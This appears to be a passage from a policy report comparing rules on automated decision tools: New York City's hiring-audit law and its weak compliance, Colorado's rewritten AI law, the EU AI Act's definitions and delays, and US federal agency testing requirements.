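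For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer uses. If two groups each have 100 applicants, and 50 in each score above the median, the ratio between the groups' rates is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, all 20 could come from the same group.

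Small groups cause a different problem, because one person's score can change the impact ratio sharply. In an example in DCWP's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median. Their ratio is 1.00, but it would have been 0.67 if only two had scored above the median. Auditors need not calculate a ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids some of these jumps, but the smallest minorities may then have no impact ratio. The published summary must still give their number of applicants and their selection or scoring rate.

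An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, and one that already uses the tool may do the same if it adds its own data. DCWP does not require the pooled data to come from employers hiring for the same type of position, so a firm hiring accountants could publish ratios based mostly on applicants for warehouse jobs.

Still, an impact ratio is easy to calculate and read, and it would make a reasonable warning sign if somebody had to investigate when it was low.

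### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* examined what a job seeker could find. The researchers recruited and trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audit reports and notices on the websites of 391 employers, mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

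The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and because the students did not apply for any, they could not have seen notices sent to people after they applied. Still, 18 reports is very few for a city where, according to surveys the researchers cite, hiring software is widespread.

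The study does not establish whether the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no report online might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the tool's role is too small to count. It might have sent its notices by post, or hidden its report on a part of its website where the students did not look. It might still be looking for an auditor, or never have heard of the law. It might also have paid for an audit and then withheld the result. Only some of these are breaches, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation applies. The researchers call this "null compliance".

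The compliance rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. If 20 did, the 18 reports would mean that 90 percent of them had complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 9 percent. The employers' replies suggest that much depends on how they themselves read the scope rule. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

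The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Hiring tools may be fairer than people fear, but employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The EEOC or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published low ratio as evidence, while an employer that publishes nothing risks a fine. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, for one violation at $1,500 every day, and argues that a discrimination case can cost far more. iTutorGroup's case cost $365,000, which is less than that maximum, but a fine near the maximum was never likely. One employer took down its report before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked why it had removed the report.

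So the law created a public record in which the worst tools are the least likely to appear. A pass mark alone would not solve this, since it would give employers another reason to hide or manipulate a bad ratio. Local Law 144 has no central register of audits. Requiring auditors to send every report to the city would do more, because employers could no longer decide which results anyone sees.

### What the auditors saw

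The interviews in *Auditing Work* support the suspicion that favourable results were more likely to be published. Between July and December 2023, the researchers spoke to 16 experts and practitioners, many of whom carried out audits or helped companies prepare for them. *Null Compliance*, which draws on the same interviews, reports that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Some auditors also said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. The sample is small, and auditors have an interest in saying this because they sell audits, but they had seen results that the public had not.

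Interviewees who knew how the law came about said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The written comments on the draft rules fit this account. Civil society groups repeatedly asked DCWP to remove the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted the words to stay, and DCWP kept them.

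Even when an employer wanted an audit, the auditor often struggled to get the data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records and may refuse to release them. The city had no power over most vendors, which are based elsewhere. Some clients had never recorded their applicants' sex or race. DCWP forbids auditors to guess these details, but interviewees said that people did so anyway, for instance by inferring ethnicity from names. One client had assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country is, which would make any impact ratio calculated from that assumption meaningless.

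The rules also let auditors choose which records to use. One auditor said someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Interviewees also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client on how to fix its tool, while others thought giving such advice made independence impossible. Some of the early audits were done by another department of the same company, which the rule appears to forbid because it bars auditors who work for the employer.

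Several interviewees were more positive and said that the law had given companies a reason to adopt broader practices for using AI responsibly. One said that the audits had left clients with a single document describing their AI system. Another compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

### How the city checked compliance

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, which was a poor way to find violations of this law because an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

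The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline, pretending to have complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The shortage of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers comply.

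DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has tested these in a hearing, and one company may account for several. But the gap is large, and DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Researchers and civil liberties campaigners had already identified all 32 companies as having published an audit, so DCWP's review left out employers that had published nothing, and nobody else was checking them.

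In its reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources for more than a complaint-driven approach. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, more help from the technology office and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The promised changes should make DCWP better at judging the audits it sees, but will do much less to address null compliance.

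The city has not rewritten the law since. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed the 2023 rule and the 2023 answers. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the hiring and daily work of the city's own employees. It does not change private employers' obligations, and it sets no deadline for finishing the study. Unlike Local Law 144, it calls for evidence about effects on people at work.

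### What Colorado gained and gave up

Colorado's original law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), applied to "high-risk" AI systems not only in employment but also in education, lending, insurance, housing, health care, legal services and essential government services. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision in one of these areas or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor had only to assist in the decision and be "capable of altering" its outcome, so almost any help from AI would count. The law defined AI, as the EU's AI Act does, by an ability to infer, so a handwritten rule like iTutorGroup's would probably have fallen outside it, as it would in New York.

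The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "automated decision-making technology", and a system no longer has to count as AI to fall under the law. The term means technology that processes personal data and computes output that somebody uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. iTutorGroup's software would meet this definition whatever technique it used. The law still exempts some simple tools, including spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

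The technology must also "materially influence" a consequential decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Clerical uses do not count. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new scope as significantly narrower. That is true of the tool's role, because the new law requires an actual effect on the outcome where the old one required only the ability to change it, but the new law covers a wider range of techniques. The change is a clear improvement for a drafter who wants to regulate by function, and the examples of ranking and scoring settle many cases that New York's weighting test leaves open.

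In return, Colorado gave up most of its evaluation requirements. The 2024 law would have required organisations that use high-risk systems to run a programme to manage the risk of discrimination and to complete an *impact assessment*. This is a written analysis of a system's purpose, benefits, data, known limits and risks of discrimination, with the metrics used to judge its performance and the plan for monitoring it in use. Organisations would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change. A separate yearly review would have had to check that each system was not causing discrimination, including discrimination based on age or disability, which New York's audit leaves out. The 2026 law contains none of these duties.

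Colorado's new law also changes what developers must disclose. The 2024 law required a developer to describe how it had evaluated a system for performance and discrimination before selling it. The developer must now describe the system's intended uses, categories of training data, instructions and "known" limitations. A developer that has never tested its product on older applicants may have no known limitation to report. *Null Compliance* describes deliberate ignorance as a familiar response to rules of this kind.

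The rewritten law still gives individuals a set of rights. From 1 January 2027, an organisation must tell people that it uses such technology, and after a decision against someone it has 30 days to explain the technology's role in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, access to the relevant evidence and authority to change the decision, and must not simply default to the system's output. This is a stronger standard than many laws set for human review, and it would have helped someone in the position of a Robodebt recipient with a false debt. The law would do less to protect applicants as a group. A rejected woman of 58 can ask what data the software used about her, but she cannot see that it rejected nearly everyone else her age, a pattern that an impact assessment should have looked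 for.

Nobody ever had to complete an assessment, so we don't know whether the assessments would have found such patterns. The system's user, or a contractor it hired, would have written them, and the law did not require an independent auditor. Some would surely have been done only as a formality. Industry objected that the whole arrangement cost too much. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, another law firm's account, reports fears that technology companies would avoid doing business in the state. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" even when he signed the 2024 law, and the AI company xAI later sued to block it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes even the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, calling it "pretty aggressive".

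The replacement passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Taft describes it as the result of several years of negotiation between people worried about costs and people who wanted more regulation, particularly to protect consumers. New York's experience gives the second group a strong argument against relying on notices. Interviewees in *Auditing Work* doubted that an audit report or a notice could help applicants decide whether to be assessed by the software, and the Cornell students could seldom find either, even with training and a list of employers. Colorado's notice after a rejection is better because it goes to the rejected applicant, but the applicant must still start the process.

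Enforcement also looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one full-time employee. From 2028 the attorney general must report the number of cases and warnings, but not what happened to the people the software assessed. Enforcement may start late, because a court order in the xAI case delays enforcement of the old law and any replacement passed in the same session until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

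Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and under the new law using automated technology is no defence. The law also divides fault between the developer and the user of a system, and it cancels contract terms that would shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. Illinois relies more heavily on discrimination law. Since January 2026 its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A law of this kind doesn't need to set a level of bias at which a tool must be withdrawn. But someone still has to discover the discrimination, and that will often depend on luck if tools aren't routinely tested.

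### One ranking tool under four rules

An employer receives 300 applications for a job. Software trained on past hires ranks the applications, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview and hire. If the recruiter is busy, she might open only the top 30. A colleague with more time might read all 300, form her own view, and use the ranking as a minor check. Both recruiters use the same software and make the final choice themselves.

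New York City's law covers the busy recruiter's tool. The ranking was the only factor for the 270 people whose applications she never opened, and screening people out is an employment decision. DCWP gives a similar example, a résumé screener that needs an audit even though it plays no part in the final decision. The tool used by the recruiter's colleague is exempt because other criteria outweigh the ranking. Colorado's 2024 law would almost certainly have covered both tools, since a ranking that assists the recruiter could change the result. Under the 2026 law, the busy recruiter's tool clearly has a material influence, but her colleague's has one only if the ranking changed somebody's chances.

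California's privacy regulator has set a higher bar for coverage. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. The careful colleague meets that standard. The busy recruiter may meet it for the 30 people she considered, but hardly for the other 270. California's separate rules on employment discrimination also cover software that only facilitates a human decision.

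| Rule | Role the tool must play | Recruiter opens only the top 30 | Recruiter reads all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Sole factor, heaviest single factor, or overrules another conclusion | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Assists, and could alter the outcome | Covered | Almost certainly covered |
| Colorado, 2026 | More than trivial, and affects the outcome | Covered | Depends on its actual effect |
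| California privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Probably covered for the other 270 | Not covered |

Other rules are worded differently. The rule for US federal agencies uses "principal basis", while the EU's AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The broader the wording, the less an official needs to know about the recruiter. Colorado's repealed test was easy to apply because it depended mostly on what the software could do. The narrower tests depend on how a particular recruiter uses the software, which can change from week to week and which usually only the employer knows. A recruiter may also believe that she ignores the software's ranking when she does not.

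Her employer could test whether the ranking affects her choices by hiding it for a random half of its vacancies. Suppose 40 percent of the people she invites to interview without the ranking are ones the tool would have placed outside the top 30, compared with 5 percent when she sees it. The ranking has then affected the outcome, whatever she believes. Few small employers have enough vacancies for such a trial, but a vendor with hundreds of clients could run it once for all of them. Colorado's new law allows the attorney general to write "objective indicators" of material influence into the rules, and this comparison could be one.

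## The EU AI Act and models with no single purpose

New York and Colorado wrote their laws for software that helps make decisions about people. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers such software too, but its drafters also had to deal with models that can write a poem, summarise a contract or judge a loan application. Most of the Act applies only to products that meet its definition of an "AI system". A system is high-risk, and subject to heavy duties, if its provider intends it for a listed use. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties whatever people use the models for, and additional duties if training took a very large amount of computing.

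These tests treat a credit-scoring tool and a general chatbot very differently. Suppose a bank buys software that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay, and another company offers the public a chatbot for any lawful use.

### Which credit-scoring tools count as AI

The chatbot clearly meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces. The definition requires some autonomy and the ability to infer outputs from inputs. A system may adapt after release but does not have to.

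Whether the credit-scoring tool qualifies as an AI system depends on how its developers built it. A tool that uses rules written by staff, such as adding 20 points for a steady job and subtracting 30 for a missed payment, falls outside the definition, as Robodebt's averaging would. The definition does cover a neural network that learned from a million past loans. Many lenders use logistic regression, a statistical method that falls between the two. A computer finds the weights that best fit the past loans, then turns an applicant's weighted total into a probability of repayment.

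In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system, and its *AI Act* page recommends them to anyone unsure whether the Act applies. The guidelines exclude basic data processing such as sorting a database, simple predictions such as forecasting sales from a past average, older chess programs that follow rules of thumb, and some methods of mathematical optimisation. The passage on optimisation also excludes linear and logistic regression, on the grounds that they infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Elsewhere the guidelines treat supervised learning as AI, and fitting a logistic regression to past loans is supervised learning, so a bank's lawyer could argue either that such a model is covered or that it is not.

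The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the boundary harder to find. It lists codes for the kinds of AI that outside assessors may check, and one code covers expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. Lawmakers evidently expect some programs built from human knowledge to count as AI. Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Tomić and Štimac to identify AI systems by their parts instead: a decision model, data and an interface. Logistic regression would presumably qualify, but a lot of ordinary office software might too.

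An unclear boundary based on technique can also affect which technique companies choose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops. The rules apply to crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be just as risky. A bank that kept logistic regression to avoid the AI Act would probably do less harm, because the model's weights are easy to inspect. But the bank's applicants would lose the Act's protections for a reason unrelated to them.

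### How a provider's stated purpose makes a system high-risk

The list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, with an exception for detecting fraud. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which EU law takes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a provider can work out its duties before it sells anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

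The weakness is that the provider writes the documents. It might sell one module that checks income, another that summarises past payments and a third that ranks applicants, and describe each as a minor aid. The draft guidelines therefore treat the modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. Under the Act, this can apply when the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, flags departures from past decisions for a person to review, or prepares material for a later assessment. Software that files loan documents into folders could qualify, but a credit-scoring system could not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means processing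 their personal data to evaluate them. For the same reason, the ranking tool for job applicants would probably be high-risk in the EU even when a careful recruiter reads all 300 applications, although New York would exempt it.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* notes that the draft guidelines keep it narrow. A provider must write down its reasons before release, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to authorities on request. This improves on New York, where an employer that decides the law does not apply leaves no record. But providers who conclude that their product isn't AI, or that its purpose isn't on the list, still register nothing.

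The chatbot has no listed purpose as long as its developer offers it for general use. But a bank could give it an applicant's payslips and ask whether to lend. A business that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, which it would struggle to fulfil without knowing much about the chatbot. The 2026 amendments therefore require the original developer to share technical documentation and known "failure modes", and to give access for testing. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use is enough to do this. The bank would then have to negotiate a supply agreement. A loan officer could also use the public chatbot on her own initiative, quite possibly without anyone finding out.

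### The computing threshold

The company that developed the model behind the chatbot must document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its failures or misuse could do damage across the EU, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of the credit-scoring tool has none of these duties, however much computing its training took, because the tool performs only one task.

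A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the threshold, though there is little reason to expect the resulting model to be noticeably more dangerous.

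Wang and colleagues object that thresholds of this kind can miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing and catch a harmless climate model that needs a great deal. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same abilities with less computing. The climate example does not apply to the EU's threshold, which covers only general-purpose models. The other two objections do apply, but the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

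Wang and colleagues would accept technical thresholds as a last resort, under three conditions: rules about use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The EU's threshold arguably meets these conditions for biological weapons, because a regulator can't wait for the first use of such a weapon before acting. Crossing the threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban, so a crude measure does less harm here than in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI.

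### Why a general-purpose model is hard to test

The bank can test its credit-scoring tool on 10,000 old loans that it kept out of the training data. Suppose 500 of the borrowers defaulted, and 300 of those are among the 1,000 loans that the tool rates riskiest. The tool has then caught 60 percent of the defaults by flagging 10 percent of the loans. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests work because of how developers build task-specific systems. The developer trained the tool to predict repayment, so evaluators know what to measure. They also know what kind of data the tool will process, so their tests can cover its whole use. Anyone with the same loans can repeat the test and get the same result.

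Even in credit, the bank knows what happened only to people who got a loan. If it used to reject most applicants without a permanent contract, it can't tell from its records how many of them would have repaid, and a tool that wrongly rejects the same kind of applicant may still look accurate. But the bank at least knows which outcomes are missing, and it could estimate them by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject.

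There is no equivalent test for the chatbot. Its underlying model was trained mainly to predict words, which isn't what people want a chatbot for. Evaluators fall back on benchmarks for broad abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues call the link between these abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". The results also depend on the instructions and further training that each business adds. A lender and a children's publisher could build products on the same model that fail in different ways. The lender's might refuse loans unfairly, and the publisher's might tell a frightening story to a four-year-old.

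General-purpose models also raise different legal problems, such as copyright, defamation and biosecurity, each with its own law and experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that a rule aimed at the model will usually be broad but shallow, because all the model's uses share only technical properties such as size. They want regulators to target uses and consequences instead.

### Testing uses, capabilities or companies

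Testing each use gives evaluators a specific purpose to test against. Once a bank decides to use the chatbot for lending, it can run the chatbot on the same 10,000 old loans and compare it with the purpose-built tool. But if 500 businesses build on one model and its developer updates it four times a year, repeating every evaluation after every update means 2,000 evaluations a year, many of them by firms with no specialist staff. Testing each use also misses criminal uses, because people who want a model's help with a crime will not submit an assessment.

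Testing capabilities takes much less work, because the developer can do it once, before release, on behalf of everyone. The results are weak evidence about uses such as lending or storytelling. They are stronger evidence when the ability itself is the danger, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon, so tests of frontier models concentrate on such abilities. Even then, failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, since better instructions or further training may bring it out.

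A regulator can also examine how a developer manages risk. This doesn't require a list of uses, because the developer's arrangements are the same whatever its customers do. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice on these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The code requires each company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

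A well-organised company can still release a dangerous model, and most of the evidence comes from the company itself. In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims about computing and test results.

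Developers also cannot foresee everything. Wang and colleagues note that the law does not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes people plan by phone. They still think developers should bear some responsibility for downstream harm, because there are few developers and they control what everyone else builds on. It is hard to determine how much responsibility they should bear when another business has retrained the model, because nobody can then cleanly separate the original model from the changes.

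Wang and colleagues also suggest looking beyond AI companies. Someone who gets a dangerous biological idea from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills, so a regulator can screen the suppliers of biological materials without evaluating any model. This is good advice where such bottlenecks exist, but it helps much less against harms that happen entirely in software. AI may also weaken the bottlenecks, for example by finding a method that uses uncontrolled materials.

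The 2026 amendments take a different approach by specifying outputs that evaluators can test for. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited companies from marketing systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if this is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards, so a provider cannot avoid the ban by describing its product as a general image editor. Evaluators could ask a general image generator for intimate images of consenting volunteers, without giving it evidence of consent, and count how often it complies. They could do this without knowing what else the system can do. However, the approach depends on people being able to recognise the prohibited output, and unfair lending advice is rarely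 recognisable from a single answer.

### Monitoring and incident reports

The Act also requires evidence from systems in use. The provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. For the credit-scoring tool, that could mean comparing predicted and actual defaults every quarter. If the tool predicts that 4 percent of borrowers in a region will default and 8 percent do, conditions have probably changed since the training data was collected, and the bank should stop relying on the score there until somebody corrects it.

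The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is between two and fifteen days, depending on the severity and type of incident (Jones Walker, 2025). Discrimination in lending can breach such laws, but it is hard to detect from a single refusal. A provider would usually discover a pattern of discrimination only through monitoring, so a provider with a weak monitoring plan would also report few incidents.

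In ordinary use the chatbot is not high-risk, so these duties do not cover it. If the model behind it poses systemic risk, the developer must report serious incidents under the rules for models instead. The Commission is already using its powers here. According to Uuk, it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards.

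### What applies in December 2026

The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses on the list, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

| Duty | Credit-scoring tool | General chatbot |
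|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | Applies now | Applies now |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Only if it talks to customers | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content as artificial | Does not apply | Applies since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| General-purpose model duties | Do not apply | Began on 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
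| High-risk requirements, such as risk management and human oversight | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 December 2027, if a business gives it a listed purpose |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | From 2 December 2027, by the bank | From 2 December 2027, if a bank uses it for credit scoring |

It is unclear when providers of high-risk systems must start monitoring them and reporting incidents. The amendments postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. These two duties are in another chapter, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. The most natural reading is that no provider has to comply before December 2027. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, which fits that reading.

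Enforcement of the rules already in force may be uneven. National authorities got their powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that each country must set up its authority before enforcement can begin in practice. The Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots whose developer also built the underlying model.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: many countries had not set up their authorities, and the technical standards on how to comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without standards, each provider would have had to guess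 what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant and might have had to redo the work later. Parliament backed the delay by 569 votes to 45 and insisted on fixed dates to make the rules predictable, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks welcomed the extra time.

The main argument against the delay is that people applying for loans and jobs go without the protections for another 16 months, while the software keeps making mistakes. For some tools the gap could last much longer. Under the amended Act, the high-risk duties apply to a system put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. A provider could release a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and go on selling the same design to private banks for years. Because a significant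 change would trigger the duties, the provider has a reason to leave the tool alone, although a model trained on old loans tends to become less accurate as the economy changes. Among these older systems, only those intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

The case for waiting is also much stronger for some duties than for others. A provider can hardly prove that its tool is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy. Reporting a serious incident needs little more than a form and an office to receive it, and the European Commission published a draft form in September 2025, according to its *AI Act* (2025) announcement. Lawmakers could have let the reporting duty start on time in countries with a working authority, giving standards bodies a record of real failures to work from.

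## How US federal agencies must test the AI they use

US federal agencies already have duties much like the ones the EU has postponed. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued one memo on using AI and another on buying it. The first gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to bring their riskiest uses of AI up to a minimum standard or stop them.

### What makes a use "high-impact"

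OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines a use of AI as *high-impact* if the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, their safety, or their access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when they meet that condition, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and hiring federal staff. An agency can decide that a listed use is not high-impact, but it must document the decision and publish a summary of its reasons.

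The memo applies its functional test only to systems that first meet its definition of AI. That definition excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so it would not cover Robodebt either. But the memo states that no system is too simple to count as AI, so a logistic regression that picks out suspicious benefit claims would probably qualify, even if a lawyer might argue that European law excludes it.

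Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but the memo doesn't explain how much weight an output must carry to be "a principal basis" for that decision. OMB's purchasing memo makes the term less clear by paraphrasing it as "the primary basis". If a benefits officer relies equally on a fraud score and a home visit, the score is arguably a principal basis for the decision but hardly the primary one.

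### What agencies must do before and after launch

An agency must test a high-impact system before launch, in a way that reflects the real-world outcomes it expects. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. Either way, the vendor sees the questions and could prepare for them next time.

The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights. The assessment must compare the system's expected benefit with the agency's existing process, a comparison New York's bias audits don't include. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate.

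Agencies must have a plan to discontinue an AI system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but they choose the level, and the memo sets no error rate at which they have to stop using it. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

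Agencies often depend on vendors for this. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped develop 72 percent of the systems in full use whose origin agencies disclosed. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to determine before a purchase whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. Where practicable, they should also see it demonstrated in conditions close to its intended use, including on the agency's own networks. The memo does not cover common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

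The contract has to preserve the right to test as well. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The school got the ban removed only in last-minute negotiations. A federal agency could not properly accept such terms for a high-stakes system, because its contracts must allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation. They also cannot stop the agency from sharing the vendor's test results internally. Ho and colleagues want OMB to clarify that "internally" includes outside evaluators the agency hires, and suggest that Congress make no-testing clauses unenforceable.

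### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems in use and withdrew four others. The Department of Labor reported full compliance, with a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor published an update.

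Agencies list their AI uses in public inventories, which contained about 3,600 uses in 2025. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses among them and found that more than 85 percent of those in operation lacked some required information about safeguards. That share has probably fallen, because Veterans Affairs, which has the most high-impact uses, added missing information around the deadline. But a completed inventory field doesn't show that the test was any good.

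FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it did not consider the tool high-impact. Agencies had little reason to seek more waivers, because they can avoid all the requirements by deciding that a use isn't high-impact or is still a pilot. A waiver lifts only the requirements it names, and the agency must report it to OMB and recertify it every year.

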